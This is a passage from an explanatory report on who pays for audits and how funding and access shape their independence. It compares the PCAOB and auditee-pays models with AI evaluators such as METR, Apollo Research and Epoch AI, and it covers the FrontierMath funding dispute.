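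A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the SEC must approve both the fee and the board's budget. The SEC cut the fee by 18.4 percent for 2026, and its chair, Paul Atkins, said that the fee "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). The board is also subject to automatic federal spending cuts and must hold back $20.6 million this year (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). Its budget would fall further, from $362 million this year to $350 million in 2027, if the SEC approves (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

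The SEC also chooses the board's members, and it appointed a retired partner-level executive of the audit firm EY as chair (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board has since planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) and proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Dropping the rule may not weaken oversight, since a board member said that the board's own inspectors would look harder at quality control (PCAOB, *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*). But a compulsory fee does not keep politics out of an overseer's work.

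It is hard to tell whether the board has made audits better, because all the large American audit firms came under it at about the same time. Accounting researchers have found some signs that it has. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries that kept its inspectors out, and found that the auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Neither study measured how many frauds the board prevented.

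### The defense of auditee pays

Having companies pay for their own audits raises a lot of money without a vote in any legislature. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that the average audit fee is roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At $10 million each, 500 companies would spend $5 billion a year, about 14 times the PCAOB's budget. The funding also grows when more companies need audits, and a company with complicated operations can hire an auditor who understands them. Illinois chose this model for its compulsory AI audits.

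Defenders add that reputation and the threat of lawsuits keep auditors honest. An auditor with 100 clients that each pay $1 million a year could keep one client's fee by hiding a fault. If there is a 5 percent chance that the truth will come out and drive every client away, the expected loss is $5 million a year, more than the fee it would keep. An auditor with only two clients would also keep $1 million by hiding the fault, but its expected loss would be just $100,000 a year. Specialists who audit frontier AI developers have only a handful of possible clients.

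Arthur Andersen lost nearly all of its many clients after Enron. The threat of that loss did not prevent the failure, perhaps because the people who managed the Enron account had more to gain from keeping it than the rest of the firm did.

In Gujarat, reputation made matters worse because factories wanted lenient auditors and could find out who they were. An auditor profits from a reputation for strictness only if the people who rely on its reports reward it. Investors do so by paying more for shares in a company whose accounts they trust. A bank choosing between AI models might also prefer one that a strict auditor has approved, but someone harmed by a model they never bought has no such influence.

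### What each payer wants to hear

Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditors who compete for developers' contracts will approve whatever they are shown. They list four other sources of money: insurers, pools run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work, and an industry-wide levy, such as the AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both need accurate findings more than satisfied clients. Two of the paper's many authors work for an AI insurer. Brundage and colleagues call for more research rather than choosing a funding model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies.

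| Payer | What it would like to hear | How steady the money is | What it may leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model is ready to release | Steady if the law requires audits, but a strict auditor can lose the contract | Models for internal use, and harm to outsiders |
| Insurer | An accurate estimate of the claims it will have to pay | Depends on how many AI policies it sells | Losses it excludes or that exceed the policy limit |
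| Government | Its policies work and its country's developers are doing well | Depends on budgets and elections | Its own uses of AI, and risks that no agency is responsible for |
| Philanthropist | The risks it worries about are real, and its grants help | Grants run out and priorities change | Everyday faults that interest few donors |
| Customer | The product works for the customer's own purposes | Lasts as long as the customer buys AI | Harm to other people, and models that nobody sells |

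Funders can also have reasons to prefer alarming results. A donor who fears a catastrophe may be quicker to renew a grant to an evaluator that finds alarming behavior, and an insurer can use a high estimate of risk to justify a high premium. Government funding can create pressure in either direction, because an agency such as CAISI may have to test AI and promote it on the same budget.

Paying from several sources would leave fewer gaps, since a government could fund tests of internal models that neither customers nor insurers would order. But it would not protect an auditor from pressure by a client that provided most of its income. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend rules that apply no matter who pays. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, developers to accept standard contract terms, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. An overseer modeled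 on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Evaluators' own rules about money

AI evaluators disagree about whether to accept developers' money. METR refuses it and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge a fair market price, as they do in established industries. Apollo won't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

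Epoch AI is funded mostly by donations but has also worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Before it accepts a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors don't subsidize its clients. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a stake in the industry's success even when a donor pays for the study.

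A dispute over Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, showed why disclosure rules matter. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

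Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see nearly all the solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which Epoch AI requested before launching the benchmark in November but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

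None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems or that o3's score was wrong, but outsiders had no independent way to check. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before reaching the agreement with OpenAI, so the benchmark might not have existed without a developer's money. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data from the start of each project.

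### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an evaluation. Since future access depends on good relations, an evaluator may hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass the developer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the amount of access shapes the whole method. An evaluator that can only send questions to a model can't examine its internal workings or the company's monitoring records.

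METR has gained more freedom over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, not audits. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In 2026, the four companies in its risk assessment had no right to approve the public report.

The companies being assessed still had considerable control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. If five companies took part and the one with the worst results withdrew, readers would see only the other four results and wouldn't know that a fifth company had taken part. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered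 the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

METR says its need for good working relationships affected these choices, but it stands by its conclusions. Knowing this, readers can judge the report more carefully, though they can't know what they are missing. Barnes, who leads METR, has also said that the organization is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing its free access to models as an example. Developers provide some of that access for METR's general research, so a company that withdrew it could disrupt far more than one evaluation.

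A central fund would not solve this problem, because it could pay an evaluator but could not make a developer hand over a model. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts", which leaves developers to decide what is appropriate. A law could set a minimum period of access before release and let evaluators publish their findings without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Such a law would also need enforcement, since many factories in Gujarat filed no audit even though the regulator could close them for it.

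Parts of the Gujarat reform would be easy to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the benchmark runs for little more than the price of the computing, and a fund could pay more to evaluators whose results the repeat runs confirmed. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation, and many of these organizations focus on one kind of risk. A fund could not send experts in deception to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, so for some risks it might have only one or two evaluators to choose from. A factory's smoke can be sampled again ten days later, but re-checks would work poorly for judgments about rare accidents, because a second evaluator could only add another opinion about the safeguard.
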